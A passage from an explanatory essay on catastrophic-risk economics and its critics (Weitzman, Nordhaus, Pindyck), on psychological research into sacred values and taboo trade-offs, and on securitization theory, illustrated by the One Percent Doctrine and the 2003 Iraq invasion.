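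With η = 2 and m = 50, the product of value and probability starts to grow only once consumption falls below a billionth of today's level, which is too little for anyone to live on.

### A bound tied to survival

Weitzman therefore puts a floor, D, under consumption, below which civilisation ends. He ties it to a quantity λ (lambda), which is a counterpart of the value of a statistical life for civilisation as a whole. It is the rate at which society would trade consumption for small cuts in the risk of its own destruction, in multiples of current consumption. The floor is

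D = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η−1)),

or simply 1/(1 + λ) when η is 2. The theorem, stated exactly, is that the price of a guaranteed future unit rises without limit as λ does.

Weitzman puts λ at roughly 100 for one person. He supposes that it is much higher for civilisation and uses 1,000 as an example. When η is 2, the share of consumption worth giving up to remove a probability q of catastrophe is qλ/(1 + qλ), before any discounting.

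| λ | Floor on consumption | Worth paying to remove a 0.5% risk | Worth paying to remove a 0.05% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% of today's | 33% of consumption | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% | 83% |

The answer is now finite, but it depends heavily on λ, the exchange rate between consumption and the survival of civilisation. Only the product of λ and the probability q matters, so a tenfold error in either is equally serious. Scientists can look for evidence about the probability, but it is hard to imagine what evidence could establish the exchange rate.

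In his 2011 article, Weitzman called infinity "a side show" because economists can remove it by capping the harm, cutting off the tail or changing the formula for utility. Each method still leaves a large number whose size depends on how they removed the infinity. His main complaint was that cost-benefit analyses of climate change gave precise-looking results that obscured this dependence.

### The warming figures of 2009

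In 2009, Weitzman tried to show that the problem was more than theoretical. He estimated that if governments tightened climate policy only gradually, the world would have about a 5% chance of warming by more than 10°C within two centuries or so, and a 1% chance of warming by more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

Weitzman began with 22 studies of climate sensitivity that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, had cited in 2007. From each study he took the level of warming that had only a 5% chance of being exceeded, and these levels averaged 7°C. He then allowed for carbon dioxide and methane that warming would release from soils and permafrost. Sensitivity is 1.2/(1 − g), where g measures how strongly warming feeds on itself, and he added 0.067 to g. This raises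 a sensitivity of 3°C, near the middle of the distribution, only to 3.6°C, but it raises 7°C, in the tail, to about 11.5°C.

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who pioneered the economics of climate change, objected to the averaging because combining independent studies narrows the uncertainty. If one study has 10 observations and another has 10,000, averaging their margins of error gives a margin more than fifteen times as wide as pooling their data would.

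Weitzman had answered an earlier version of this criticism in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He thought most climate scientists would see the studies as rival models, whose disagreements do not cancel out as measurement errors do. He allowed that the chance of exceeding 10°C might be 2% instead of 5%, but said that 2% would still disturb him.

Later evidence has shifted towards Nordhaus's view on this point. In 2021 the IPCC gave a best estimate for climate sensitivity of 3°C and a "very likely" range of 2 to 5°C, which it defines as a probability of at least 90%. That leaves much less probability above 7°C than Weitzman's average did, although it doesn't include all the slow releases of carbon that he added.

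### Nordhaus on the conditions for infinity

Nordhaus's more basic objection is that a fat tail alone does not make the expected loss infinite. Suppose the chance of consumption falling below a fraction c of its normal level is about c^a, so that a smaller a means a fatter tail. Nordhaus showed that the expected loss is then infinite only if η is greater than 1 + a.

If η is 3, halving consumption quadruples the harm, so each of the disaster grades above corresponds to another halving. If the probability also halves with each grade, *a* is 1 and the loss is infinite, because η is greater than *a* + 1. If the probability falls eightfold with each grade, *a* is 3 and the loss is finite, because η is less than *a* + 1, even though this tail is also fat by the usual definition.

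To find a realistic value of *a*, Nordhaus collected the falls in output per person that 188 countries suffered between 1950 and 2007, mostly from wars and swings in commodity prices. He estimated *a* at 4.2 across all declines of at least 15%, and at about 2.4 for declines of more than 70%. Taking 3 as a round figure, he concluded that the theorem would hold only if η were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally find.

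This is good evidence that ordinary economic disasters do not have the tail the theorem needs, but it is weaker evidence about climate. A country in ruins can still trade with its neighbours and receive aid, which would not be true if every country were in ruins. The tail also got fatter the further out Nordhaus looked, where he had the fewest cases. In Weitzman's model, the *logarithm* of consumption has a fat tail, which makes extreme falls far more likely than in Nordhaus's version, so the result doesn't need a high η. No one can tell from history which version is right for a kind of disaster that has never happened.

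Nordhaus also argued that the utility formula has absurd implications when consumption is near zero. It implies that spending $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid would be worthwhile even if the asteroid had only a 10^−1,000,000 probability of destroying everything. He also used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core records to argue that climate sensitivity could not be much above 12°C. Weitzman, who had already granted that there might be such a limit, replied that the damage at the limit could still be almost anything.

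Finally, the theorem does not model policies. An infinite expected loss is relevant to deciding what to do only if some action would change it. Nordhaus noted that if no available policy could stop the worst asteroids, those asteroids would have no bearing on which policy to choose.

Nordhaus distinguished *strong tail dominance*, where the best policy keeps changing as analysts include rarer and rarer events, from *weak tail dominance*, where rare events matter a great deal but the best policy eventually stops changing much. Suppose a city is setting a minimum distance between buildings and a fault line. If planning for the 100-year earthquake gives 100 metres, and planning for rarer ones gives 200, then 400, then 1,000, and so on without limit, the city faces strong tail dominance and has no best distance. Nordhaus found no proven case of strong tail dominance, in climate change or elsewhere,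 but he did not conclude that analysts can ignore tails.

### Other catastrophes

If the theorem applies to climate change, it may also apply to many other risks. Nordhaus mentioned asteroids, enslavement by robots, earthquakes and financial meltdowns. Rendall reports that Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, warned that people who accepted the theorem would "drown in a sea of anxiety". They might even find it rational to start preventive wars over barely visible shifts in power.

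Weitzman had himself listed about half a dozen other possible catastrophes, including pandemics, nuclear proliferation and runaway computer systems. He allowed that each might need its own analysis but thought climate change the most worrying. Astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids strike, and by his figures 20°C of warming was thousands of times more likely than such a strike over the next two centuries. He was also less worried about genetically modified crops, which Taleb and colleagues classed as a risk of ruin. He reasoned that nature has already tried countless mutations, and that plants humans design for their own purposes are unlikely to outcompete the survivors.

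These comparisons are sensible, but they rely on probabilities and causes. If several of the losses were infinite, nobody could use the theorem to divide a budget among them, just as nobody can use Pascal's arithmetic to choose between rival gods. Weitzman later became less definite about his ranking. In *How does climate stack up against other worst case scenarios*, an extract from their book published by Ensia, he and fellow economist Gernot Wagner found it hard to say which of these dangers most needed attention.

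### Thin tails and strong action

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, argued in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010) that a fat tail does not necessarily justify drastic cuts in emissions and that a thin one can, contrary to what many readers took from the dispute. He argued that it makes little sense for an extra unit of consumption to become infinitely valuable. If that value is limited, the infinite result disappears even with a fat tail. A thin-tailed distribution can then justify *more* spending than a fat-tailed one, depending on the limit, people's aversion to risk and how much damage warming does.

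As a crude example, suppose one forecast gives a 20% chance of a harm of 20 and no chance of anything worse, while another gives a 5% chance of a harm of 20 and a 1% chance of a harm of 100,000. The expected harm is 4 under the first forecast and 1,001 under the second. But if no harm can count for more than 100, the second total drops to 2, and the forecast without the extreme disaster gives the stronger case for action.

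Thin tails can justify strong action, but they do not necessarily do so. In *Uncertain Outcomes and Climate Change Policy* (2009), Pindyck fitted thin-tailed distributions to published estimates of warming and its economic impact. Society's willingness to pay to limit warming was generally below 2% of consumption, which he considered consistent with moderate cuts in emissions. Larger figures required extreme assumptions or a substantial shift in the expected temperatures.

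### Insurance against a finite loss

Weitzman argued that if a policymaker thinks his fat-tailed model and a critic's thin-tailed one are equally likely to be right, policy should lean towards the fat-tailed model, because wrongly dismissing it would do much more harm than wrongly dismissing the other. Rendall adapted this argument in his example of the homeowner with two advisers.

This reply is much stronger when the possible harm is finite. If the policymaker gives any credence to the infinite column in the table of disaster grades, Pascal's Revenge applies and the degree of trust makes no difference. If the harm stops at grade 10, different degrees of trust would support very different premiums, because the expected harm is about 1,024 for someone who finds the two columns equally credible and about 21 for someone who gives the more alarming one a 1% chance.

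Rendall, who regards the ruin of the planet as a finite loss, thinks Weitzman's phrase "unlimited downside exposure" meant only that the loss could be large enough for a small probability of it to dominate the decision. Some writers took the phrase to mean that climate change could have literally infinite costs. Rendall's reading fits Weitzman's remarks about the side show.

Rendall also suggests a rule, adapted from the philosopher Hans Jonas, that governments should rule out gambles with the survival of civilisation rather than calculate costs and benefits each time. To keep the rule from forbidding nearly everything, he limits it to a few dangers with a well-understood mechanism, such as climate change and nuclear war. People would still have to argue about which dangers belong on the list, and if the loss is finite, some very small risk might be worth taking.

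### A new Pascal's wager

Rendall, who favours strong climate policy, defends Weitzman's reasoning as Pascalian wagering. Critics have used the same comparison as an accusation. In the New York Times Magazine, the economist Paul Krugman cited Weitzman and wrote that a significant chance of utter catastrophe, "rather than the details of cost-benefit calculations", makes the strongest case for climate policy. *Pascal’s Green Wager*, published in the religious magazine First Things, replied that his argument was Pascal's wager without the infinity that Pascal needed.

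Krugman's argument didn't need infinite stakes, because he was talking about a significant chance of catastrophe and not a minute one. On any ordinary calculation, it is worth spending a great deal to avoid a 5% risk of ruin. But he was wrong to contrast the risk of catastrophe with the details of cost-benefit analysis. How much we should spend to avoid the risk depends on those details, as the table for λ shows, and Weitzman's point was that economists should be more open about them.

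In *Decision theory and the doom scenario of climate catastrophe*, a guest post on the climate scientist Judith Curry's blog, Bergkamp called the theorem a mathematical version of Pascal's wager that would require society to spend a theoretically infinite amount. Weitzman, however, explicitly denied that society should spend all its income on climate change. Bergkamp correctly notes that people can collect evidence about the climate but not, on Pascal's account, about God. He offers this difference as a criticism, but it makes the climate argument much easier to correct.

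Some supporters based their case on the probabilities rather than on infinity. *Take that, Bjørn*, an article in the environmental magazine Grist about an early version of Weitzman's paper, argued that the chance of warming of 6°C or more was far higher than the 3% he discussed, because thawing permafrost and a dying Amazon would add to emissions. Scientists can test that claim.

### What remains open in climate policy

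The exchange leaves little support for the idea that a fat tail justifies any amount of spending. The infinite result depends on assuming that harm has no limit, and Weitzman gave up using that result as a guide to spending. He and Nordhaus also agreed that analysts should study extreme outcomes, so a cost-benefit analysis that covers only the most likely warming is incomplete.

Weitzman placed the burden of proof on economists who leave extreme outcomes out of their analyses. Nordhaus thought the theorem's assumptions were too specific to justify reversing that burden so broadly, and in 2011 he concluded that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies.

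Nor did the mathematics settle how much damage extreme warming would do. Weitzman pointed out that Nordhaus's formula, if extended to 10°C, gives a loss of only 19% of world output. Over two centuries, that is equivalent to cutting annual growth from 2% to 1.9%. Yet he cited a study which found that, with 11 to 12°C of warming, more than half of today's population would live where the heat could at times kill a person within about six hours. (Nordhaus, as Weitzman acknowledged, never intended the formula for such temperatures.)

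Nordhaus and Weitzman also disagreed about whether governments could change policy in time. According to Rendall, Nordhaus argued that a catastrophe would require the climate to be improbably sensitive, the damage improbably high, and scientists and governments improbably complacent as the warning signs appeared. Weitzman replied that the warning might come too late. If carbon dioxide peaked at 800 parts per million and all emissions then stopped, the concentration would still be about 650 after a century and 500 after a thousand years, compared with 280 before industrialisation.

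Weitzman thought fat tails favoured deeper cuts in emissions but could not say how much deeper. He also wanted research on cooling the planet in an emergency by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere, which might be cheap and fast but could have serious side effects. Burying carbon dioxide underground also carries a risk, because the gas might escape. Since these remedies may have fat tails too, choosing among them requires estimating how much each one reduces the danger, what it costs, and what could go wrong.

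## Why weighing a sacred value is treated as an offence

Weitzman's λ is a price for the survival of civilisation. Economists can argue about how high it should be, but many people would object to naming a price at all. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, explained this reaction as a way of protecting sacred values.

A *sacred value*, on their definition, is one that a moral community treats as having "infinite or transcendental significance", so its members may not compare it with ordinary goods or trade it for them. It need not be religious. Racial equality is sacred to many liberals, and individual autonomy is sacred to many libertarians.

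This definition combines infinite value with a refusal to compare. Someone who considers a child's life sacred will object to weighing it against anything else, even if the child's life is judged to be worth more. Tetlock and colleagues think this is because some relationships require people to deny that they can make such comparisons, and write that "To compare is to destroy." A mother who works out the price at which she would sell her daughter has already failed as a mother, even if she then rejects an offer as too low.

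Weighing a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as a child's life against money, is a *taboo trade-off*, while weighing two sacred values against each other, such as the lives of two children, is a *tragic trade-off*. Tetlock and colleagues predicted that people would respond with outrage to anyone who considered a taboo trade-off. These people would think the offender cruel or irrational, feel anger and disgust, and want to punish both the offender and anyone who let the offender off. They also predicted that people who had merely thought about such a trade-off themselves would feel tainted and act to reaffirm the value, which the researchers called *moral cleansing*.

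### Students and a hospital director

Between 1991 and 1994, Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 undergraduates from campus political groups, from libertarians to Marxists. The students judged five routine purchases, such as food, a house and a lawyer's services, and nine taboo ones, such as votes, human organs and the right to adopt an orphan. On a scale from 1 to 7, their outrage averaged 4.48 for the taboo purchases and 2.68 for the routine ones. There were only 12 libertarians, and they were hardly bothered by either kind.

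In one item, the researchers asked the students how they would react if someone brought up such a trade in ordinary conversation, and whether they would want to end it quickly. This was the study's most direct question about closing down debate, but the researchers didn't report its average separately, so the outrage scores are only indirect evidence that people want to close debate down.

They also asked the students to help a campaign against the legal sale of adoption rights. Liberals and conservatives were more willing to volunteer if they had just read the list of taboo purchases. Liberals' average willingness was 5.68 if asked after reading the list and 4.35 if asked before. The order made no difference to libertarians, who were fairly favourable to a market in adoption rights, or to Marxists, who also disliked many ordinary purchases.

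The second experiment tested whether thinking about a taboo trade-off is itself an offence. It had 228 participants, who read about Robert, a hospital director. In the taboo version, Robert could pay for a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or spend the $1 million on other things, such as better equipment and salaries that would attract talented doctors. In the tragic version, there was one liver and another boy, aged six, who needed it just as badly. Some participants read that Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly, and others that he found it very difficult and thought for a long time. These were the average levels of outrage:

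| Choice | What Robert did | After long thought | Quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnny or $1 million | Saved Johnny | 3.43 | 1.51 |
| Johnny or $1 million | Kept the money for the hospital | 5.71 | 5.14 |
| Johnny or another boy | Saved Johnny | 3.05 | 4.43 |
| Johnny or another boy | Saved the other boy | 3.33 | 4.31 |

Averaged over both outcomes, outrage rose from 3.23 to 4.48 when Robert deliberated for a long time over the taboo choice, between a child and a sum of money. It fell from 4.37 to 3.18 when he did so over the tragic choice, between two children.

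Most of the rise in the taboo case came from the version in which Robert saved Johnny. He did what participants wanted, but they still thought much less of him if he had needed time to decide. Participants who read that Robert thought for a long time about the money were also the most willing to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign.

Robert's decision still mattered more than how long he took to make it, and even the slow Robert who saved Johnny scored below the midpoint of the scale, so participants were cool towards him rather than furious. A Robert who struggled to decide was also presumably close to choosing the budget over the boy, and the experiment can't show whether participants disliked him for that or for the time he took.

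### What happens to people who do the sums

A cost-benefit study of a danger to human life is a long, usually public deliberation about a taboo trade-off. The official who commissions it is in much the same position as the slow Robert. The public may think less of the official even if the study recommends the safest option, so an official who expects this has a reason not to commission one.

The closest evidence outside the psychology laboratory comes from research on juries. In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service a case about a car accident, and varied whether the manufacturer had analysed risks and costs beforehand. Participants were more likely to award punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company rather than compensate a victim, if the company had weighed risk against cost. Following the methods government agencies use did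 not help the company. Participants penalised it more heavily when its calculations had assigned a higher value to a life.

A real jury in Los Angeles had just done something similar. In 1999 it awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors after passengers suffered severe burns in a Chevrolet Malibu. According to Viscusi, this was partly because the company had compared the risk of such fires with the cost of changing the design. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, was not surprised by the experiment, given the earlier scandal over Ford's use of a cost-benefit analysis to reject an $11 safety change to the Pinto.

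Factors other than outrage at a taboo trade-off could also explain the penalties. An analysis proves that the company knew about the danger, which is an ordinary reason to punish it. Viscusi thinks the higher value of life raised the penalty by giving jurors a larger number to start from. In later experiments that Viscusi reported in *Punitive Damages*, mock jurors again punished companies for weighing risk against cost, but the size of the awards depended on how the company presented its analysis.

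If companies respond by not doing the analysis, the public may end up less safe. *Pricing lives for corporate and governmental risk decisions* suggests that this has happened in the car industry. It describes General Motors' trouble with faulty ignition switches as typical of companies that do little systematic weighing of cost and risk, and suggests that huge jury awards may have discouraged them from doing it.

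### How firm sacred values are

Tetlock and colleagues described a sacred value as one that a community *declares* to be infinite, though its members may behave otherwise. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) tested whether people would stand by such declarations when questioned. They used the term *protected values* for values that people say they would not give up for any benefit.

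Their practical concern was surveys. Suppose a government asks ten people how much extra tax they would pay to save a forest. Nine say $50, and the tenth says no amount would be too much. If the government takes the tenth answer literally, the average is infinite and one person decides the result for everyone. If somebody else puts an infinite value on the loggers' livelihoods, the survey gives no way to rank the options, just as Pascal's arithmetic gives no way to rank a ban that has its own chance of catastrophe.

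Baron and Leshner found that simple challenges often led people to stop treating a value as absolute. In one experiment, they asked people to imagine a benefit great enough to justify breaking some of their protected values, such as a rule against causing the extinction of a fish species. People challenged on half of the topics held absolute values on 48% of those topics before the challenge and 34% after it. On the other topics, the share stayed at about 46%.

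In another experiment, 49 people played a regulator deciding whether to approve genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms ranged from a few stomach aches to the extinction of several wild species. Some participants said they would accept a particular harm only if there was no chance of it, or not even then. Yet when the benefit was certain, they approved the wheat in 43% of such cases if the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million, and in 7.5% if it was 1 in 10. If the harm were really infinite, this difference in probability should not have mattered. (As Baron and Leshner acknowledge, the participants may simply have treated 1 in 10 million as zero.)

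They concluded that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". That goes a little far, because even at 1 in 10 million, people with protected values rejected the wheat more often than they approved it, and most protected values survived the request for counterexamples. The samples were also small and mostly made up of students. Still, the results show that analysts should ask a few more questions before they accept that a value is infinite.

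Someone who holds a sacred value may not be trying to protect as much of something as possible. Baron and Spranca's *Protected Values* (1997) proposed that these values are rules about what people may do, rather than judgments about results. Baron and Leshner described a dam that threatened 20 species of fish. Opening it for a month each year would save them but wipe out 2 other species downstream. Someone with an absolute rule against causing extinctions might leave the dam shut and lose 20 species to avoid killing 2. Placing infinite value on species would not support that choice, because it gives no reason to prefer the larger loss.

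Tetlock (2003) reported in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once it is presented as a routine or a tragic one. The hospital experiment suggests how this might work. Better equipment and more talented doctors would presumably save other patients, so Robert's choice was arguably between Johnny and them. But participants read about a choice between Johnny and a sum of money, and judged Robert on that basis.

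Similarly, an official can describe money spent on preventing one danger as money unavailable for preventing another. This is fair if money saved on the first would go to other safety measures. If it would go to a tax cut, the description is misleading, and people have reason to feel tricked.

### When offers of money backfire

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, doubted that experiments that gave students unrealistic choices could reveal how firm sacred values are. They instead surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. All the participants opposed the compromises in question, but some, whom the researchers called moral absolutists, would not accept them for any benefit to their people. This group included the 46% of settlers who thought that Jews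 must never give up any of the Land of Israel.

Each participant responded to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In the first version shown to settlers, Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank. The second added $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. In the third, instead of the money, the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

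The extra benefits reduced opposition among people who were not absolutists, as an economist would expect, but increased both anger and support for violence among absolutists. The same thing happened when the extra benefit was a life in peace rather than money, so a dislike of cash alone does not explain the reaction.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect. When the other side gave up something sacred, the odds that a Palestinian absolutist student would express intense anger and disgust fell by about half, and the odds that an absolutist settler would express intense support for violence fell by three quarters. The concession seems to have turned a trade-off that was taboo for one side into one that was tragic for both. Greater confidence that the deal would work did not explain the drop.

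These results are compatible with Baron and Leshner's, whose participants had to think of their own reasons for making an exception, on topics that mostly did not affect their lives. The settlers and refugees were offered a deal for something they thought their people could not sell. People who run a public consultation on a local hazard may meet either reaction, and should be especially careful about offering compensation to residents who regard the place as sacred. But the deals were hypothetical, and a violent conflict over land may be a poor guide to disputes about regulation.

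Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the hospital experiment, but related research has continued. *Big Data in Insurance*, a 2026 study of customers' objections to insurers' use of personal data, reviewed earlier work and found consistent evidence that people with protected values resist trade-offs and often react with anger. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, also from 2026, describes two brain-imaging studies that found less activity in some frontal regions when people were willing to fight and die for sacred values than for other values. This fits the idea that they were not weighing costs and benefits, but both studies selected people with extreme views.

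Such commitments can last for years. According to *What Sustains Wars* (2025), jihadists in Spanish prisons remained as attached to their group and their religion after an average of more than four and a half years, while gang members became less attached to theirs. But peers can still influence people with such commitments. *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values* (2019), a study of about 30 supporters of an Al Qaeda associate, found that they lowered their stated willingness to fight and die after hearing that their peers were less willing, even though the peers' answers outraged them. If a community makes a value sacred, it makes sense that the community can also relax it, while an outsider's money cannot.

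### The price of the world's ecosystems

In 1997, Costanza, d'Arge and colleagues tried to put a price on everything nature does for people, in *The value of the world's ecosystem services and natural capital*. They estimated that ecosystems provided services worth $16 trillion to $54 trillion a year, with an average of $33 trillion, and treated this as a minimum. The world's gross national product was then about $18 trillion.

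In *Why not to calculate the value of the world's ecosystem services*, the economist Michael Toman (1998) replied that $33 trillion a year was a serious underestimate of infinity. His objection was based on economics, not on defending a sacred value against it. The economic value of something is what people would give up to keep it or accept for losing it. People cannot pay $33 trillion a year out of an income of $18 trillion, and no payment could compensate them for losing every ecosystem, because they would not survive the loss.

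A group of ecologists and economists who met in 1998 came to a similar view. One of them wrote in Times Higher Education that the total value may be indefinable or infinite, and that economists should instead value the changes a particular policy would cause. If draining a marsh would create farmland worth $2 million but cause $3 million of flood damage, a council can decide to keep the marsh without knowing what all the world's marshes are worth.

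This is a good model for arguments about catastrophe. People may be right that no sum could make up for the end of civilisation, but a single policy only changes the chance of disaster, and people accept small risks to things they call priceless all the time. In Baron and Leshner's example, someone crosses a street, at some risk of being killed, to collect $1,000.

Discussion continued after the $33 trillion figure was published. Costanza, de Groot and colleagues (2014) admitted that it had been crude, but they could point to rapidly growing interest in ecosystem services among researchers and policymakers. Others still objected to such prices. The philosopher Mark Sagoff argued that moral, aesthetic and spiritual reasons are enough to protect the magnificent parts of nature, and that markets already price its services correctly, even where the price is zero. *Putting a Price on Ecosystem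 Services*, in Issues in Science and Technology, expressed doubt that appeals to nature's usefulness would persuade people to conserve the places they love for other reasons. An economist can answer these arguments, so people can refuse to use a price without refusing to discuss it.

It can be harder to question a sacred value among people who share a cause. In *The boundaries of the thinkable*, Tetlock and Oppenheimer (2008) asked whether a good environmentalist could support tradable pollution permits, French-style nuclear power, or the low priority given to climate change by the Copenhagen Consensus, a project that ranks the world's problems. They thought there was no precise answer, because the boundaries of such movements are vague and keep shifting. But people who ask why a group's central values are so special tend to look stupid or malicious to its members.

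Scientists have sacred values too. If a researcher proposed weighing the advantages of faking data, few scientists would consider the proposal, and most people would approve of their refusal.

### Dennett's conversation-stoppers

That example suggests that some refusals to deliberate are useful. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the general case for them in his lecture *The Moral First Aid Manual* (1986). He pointed out that nobody has time to consider everything relevant to a moral decision, and that no ethical theory has produced a practical method for doing so.

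Dennett imagined a philosophy department that has to award a twelve-year fellowship to the most promising graduate student in the country. It receives 250,000 applications, and reading them all properly would use up the money for the award. Colleagues he asked tended to suggest cutting the pile with a few crude criteria, such as grades, then drawing lots to leave 50 or 100 applications to read carefully. The department will almost certainly miss the best candidate, but it has no better method in the time available.

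Dennett thought that all real decisions are like this, including the ones people make in their own heads. People therefore need *conversation-stoppers*, considerations that end deliberation. His examples include "But that would be murder" and "But that would be to break a promise." A good conversation-stopper has to seem reasonable to reasonable people, or they will ask for its justification, then for a justification of that, and never finish.

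This led Dennett to a qualified defence of rights. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham had dismissed natural rights as "nonsense upon stilts". Dennett replied that they might be *good* nonsense, because the stilts keep them above the endless demand for reasons. An appeal to rights can stop an argument, at least for a while, even though nobody has found a final proof that rights exist.

Too much reflection can also do direct harm. Dennett borrowed a case from the writer Douglas Hofstadter in which twenty people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who presses it gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person does, those who held back get nothing. Nobody should press, but one of the twenty might have a moment of doubt, and the cleverer the others are, the sooner they will realise this and worry that someone will press. A group that followed a simple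 rule without thinking about it would do better.

Slate Star Codex's *Against Interminable Arguments* (2016) tentatively suggests a more social reason for leaving some questions alone. In the musical *Fiddler on the Roof*, a peaceful town starts shouting whenever anyone mentions an old quarrel about whether an animal someone sold was a horse or a mule. Once a group has argued over such a question many times without progress, reopening it may do more harm than good. That is a reason to drop the subject, but not to treat one side as having won.

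### When a warning should end the discussion

Piper (2018), in *For and Against Moral Conversation-Stoppers*, accepts that conversation-stoppers are useful in practice but argues that being habitually suspicious of them has moral and philosophical benefits. *Conversation Halters*, a blog post about ways of cutting off debate, recommends similar alertness. Its list includes appeals to absolute certainty and to permanent unknowability, either of which can appear in arguments about catastrophe.

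Never questioning an absolute value can do great harm. In *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous*, the cognitive scientist Steven Sloman describes Paul Jennings Hill, who believed that abortion was murder and killed a doctor and the doctor's bodyguard. "But that would be murder", one of Dennett's examples, should have stopped Hill, but he used the same idea to justify killing.

Dennett only partly disagreed with the suspicious view, because he held that no fixed feature of our thinking is exempt from rational assessment. A conversation-stopper saves time now, and people can examine it when they have more time.

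His argument is strongest in emergencies. A dam operator who sees water coming through the wall should order an evacuation without first estimating its cost. A legislature that spends three years on a climate bill can't consider everything either, but it has time to ask how likely the harm is, what the bill would cost and whether another measure would work better.

The conversation-stopper "But that would be to break a promise" refers to a familiar kind of act, and listeners can usually tell whether it applies. It rules out one option and leaves others open. By contrast, "But that could end civilisation" depends on a forecast, which may be exactly what the two sides disagree about, and the speaker often wants one particular remedy. An opponent may reply that the remedy could also end civilisation, as in Manson's story of the depression and the nuclear war. Someone then has to compare the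 two dangers, so the objection doesn't end the conversation.

Warnings of catastrophe have a better claim to protection from being weighed against other things when they rest on a rule that people have already debated. Baron and Leshner mention an old argument that some rules should be followed without exception because people are bad at recognising the real exceptions. Most political terrorists think they are acting for the greater good, and hardly any have turned out to be right, so it is better never to commit terrorism, even when it seems justified. Rendall's rule against gambling with the survival of civilisation could similarly spare governments from reconsidering the question each time somebody offers them a tempting gamble.

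Few people seem to hold their protected values for this reason. When Baron and Leshner offered it as a possible explanation for calling an action unacceptable, participants chose it in 9% of cases. In 38%, they said they could not imagine any situation in which the action would be acceptable. A rule might be wise even if its supporters have never thought about why. But they would need to let others reconsider it if the danger turned out to be much smaller than they had believed, or the remedy turned out to be more dangerous.

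## How claims of existential threat move decisions out of ordinary politics

People can reconsider a rule only if the decision is still theirs. Leaders who persuade others that survival is at stake may be able to act without the usual debates, votes and court challenges, a process called securitization. The public may then never discuss costs and probabilities, even if nobody thinks it shameful to do so.

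### From a warning to emergency measures

The Danish political scientist Ole Wæver introduced the idea in a 1989 working paper, when scholars were arguing about whether "security" should cover poverty and migration as well as armies. Wæver asked what happens when a leader *calls* something a security problem. He started from the philosopher J. L. Austin's observation that some statements are actions, as when someone marries by saying "I do" at a wedding. Wæver thought that a leader who calls something a security threat is likewise acting, by claiming a special right to use whatever means are needed to stop it.

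Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde developed this into a full theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Baele and Thomson's *Securitization Theory* describes the usual sequence. A speaker with authority tells an audience that there is a threat to the survival of something they value, such as the state or the nation, and that only extraordinary measures can save it. If the audience accepts both claims, the government can break rules that would otherwise bind it.

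A speech that presents an issue as an existential threat is a *securitizing move*. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that the issue is securitized only if the relevant audience accepts the claim. In March 2020, Emmanuel Macron told the French that they were at war with the coronavirus, and most of them accepted a lockdown. Sweden's leaders mostly avoided such language and appealed to individual responsibility.

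The theory is about how people come to treat something as a threat, and it leaves open whether they are right. Critical Legal Thinking points out that traffic accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do, yet only terrorism has led governments to suspend civil rights and set up vast surveillance programmes. That comparison is a little unfair, because road deaths change slowly from year to year, whereas a single attack could be much worse than any so far. But a government making this argument would have to say how likely such an attack was.

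Wæver and his colleagues generally regarded securitization as a failure of normal politics. They preferred *desecuritization*, which means returning an issue to ordinary bargaining.

### The case for invading Iraq

In late 2001, American officials learned that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. Suskind argued that this became a guiding principle of the administration's policy, including on Iraq.

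The doctrine adds a threshold to Schell's rule. Suppose a nuclear attack would kill 100,000 people and a war to prevent it would kill 20,000. If the chance of the attack is 1%, the expected number of deaths without a war is 1,000, so the war would do much more harm than it prevented. A government that treats the 1% as a certainty compares 20,000 deaths with 100,000 and goes to war. Applied consistently, the doctrine would also count against invading Iraq, since the invasion surely had more than a 1% chance of causing a disaster of its own.

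Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, made a similar argument in public in September 2002. She conceded that nobody could be sure how soon Saddam Hussein might acquire nuclear weapons, but said that "we don't want the smoking gun to be a mushroom cloud". President George W. Bush used the same image in a speech in October. Both treated the lack of proof as a reason to hurry, because conclusive proof would come only with the explosion.

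Within days of Bush's speech, Congress authorised the use of force, by 296 votes to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016) note in *‘Securitization’ revisited* that most Americans came to believe Saddam had usable weapons of mass destruction. The invasion began in March 2003.

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, politicians argued over whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, whether United Nations inspectors needed more time, and whether to act without the Security Council's approval. Millions of people marched against the war. There was much less scrutiny of how likely Saddam Hussein was to use such weapons against the United States, what the war would cost, and who would govern Iraq afterwards. When Lawrence Lindsey, President Bush's economic adviser, suggested the war might cost $100 billion to $200 billion, the White House budget director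 dismissed the figure as very high. The war eventually cost the US government more than $800 billion.

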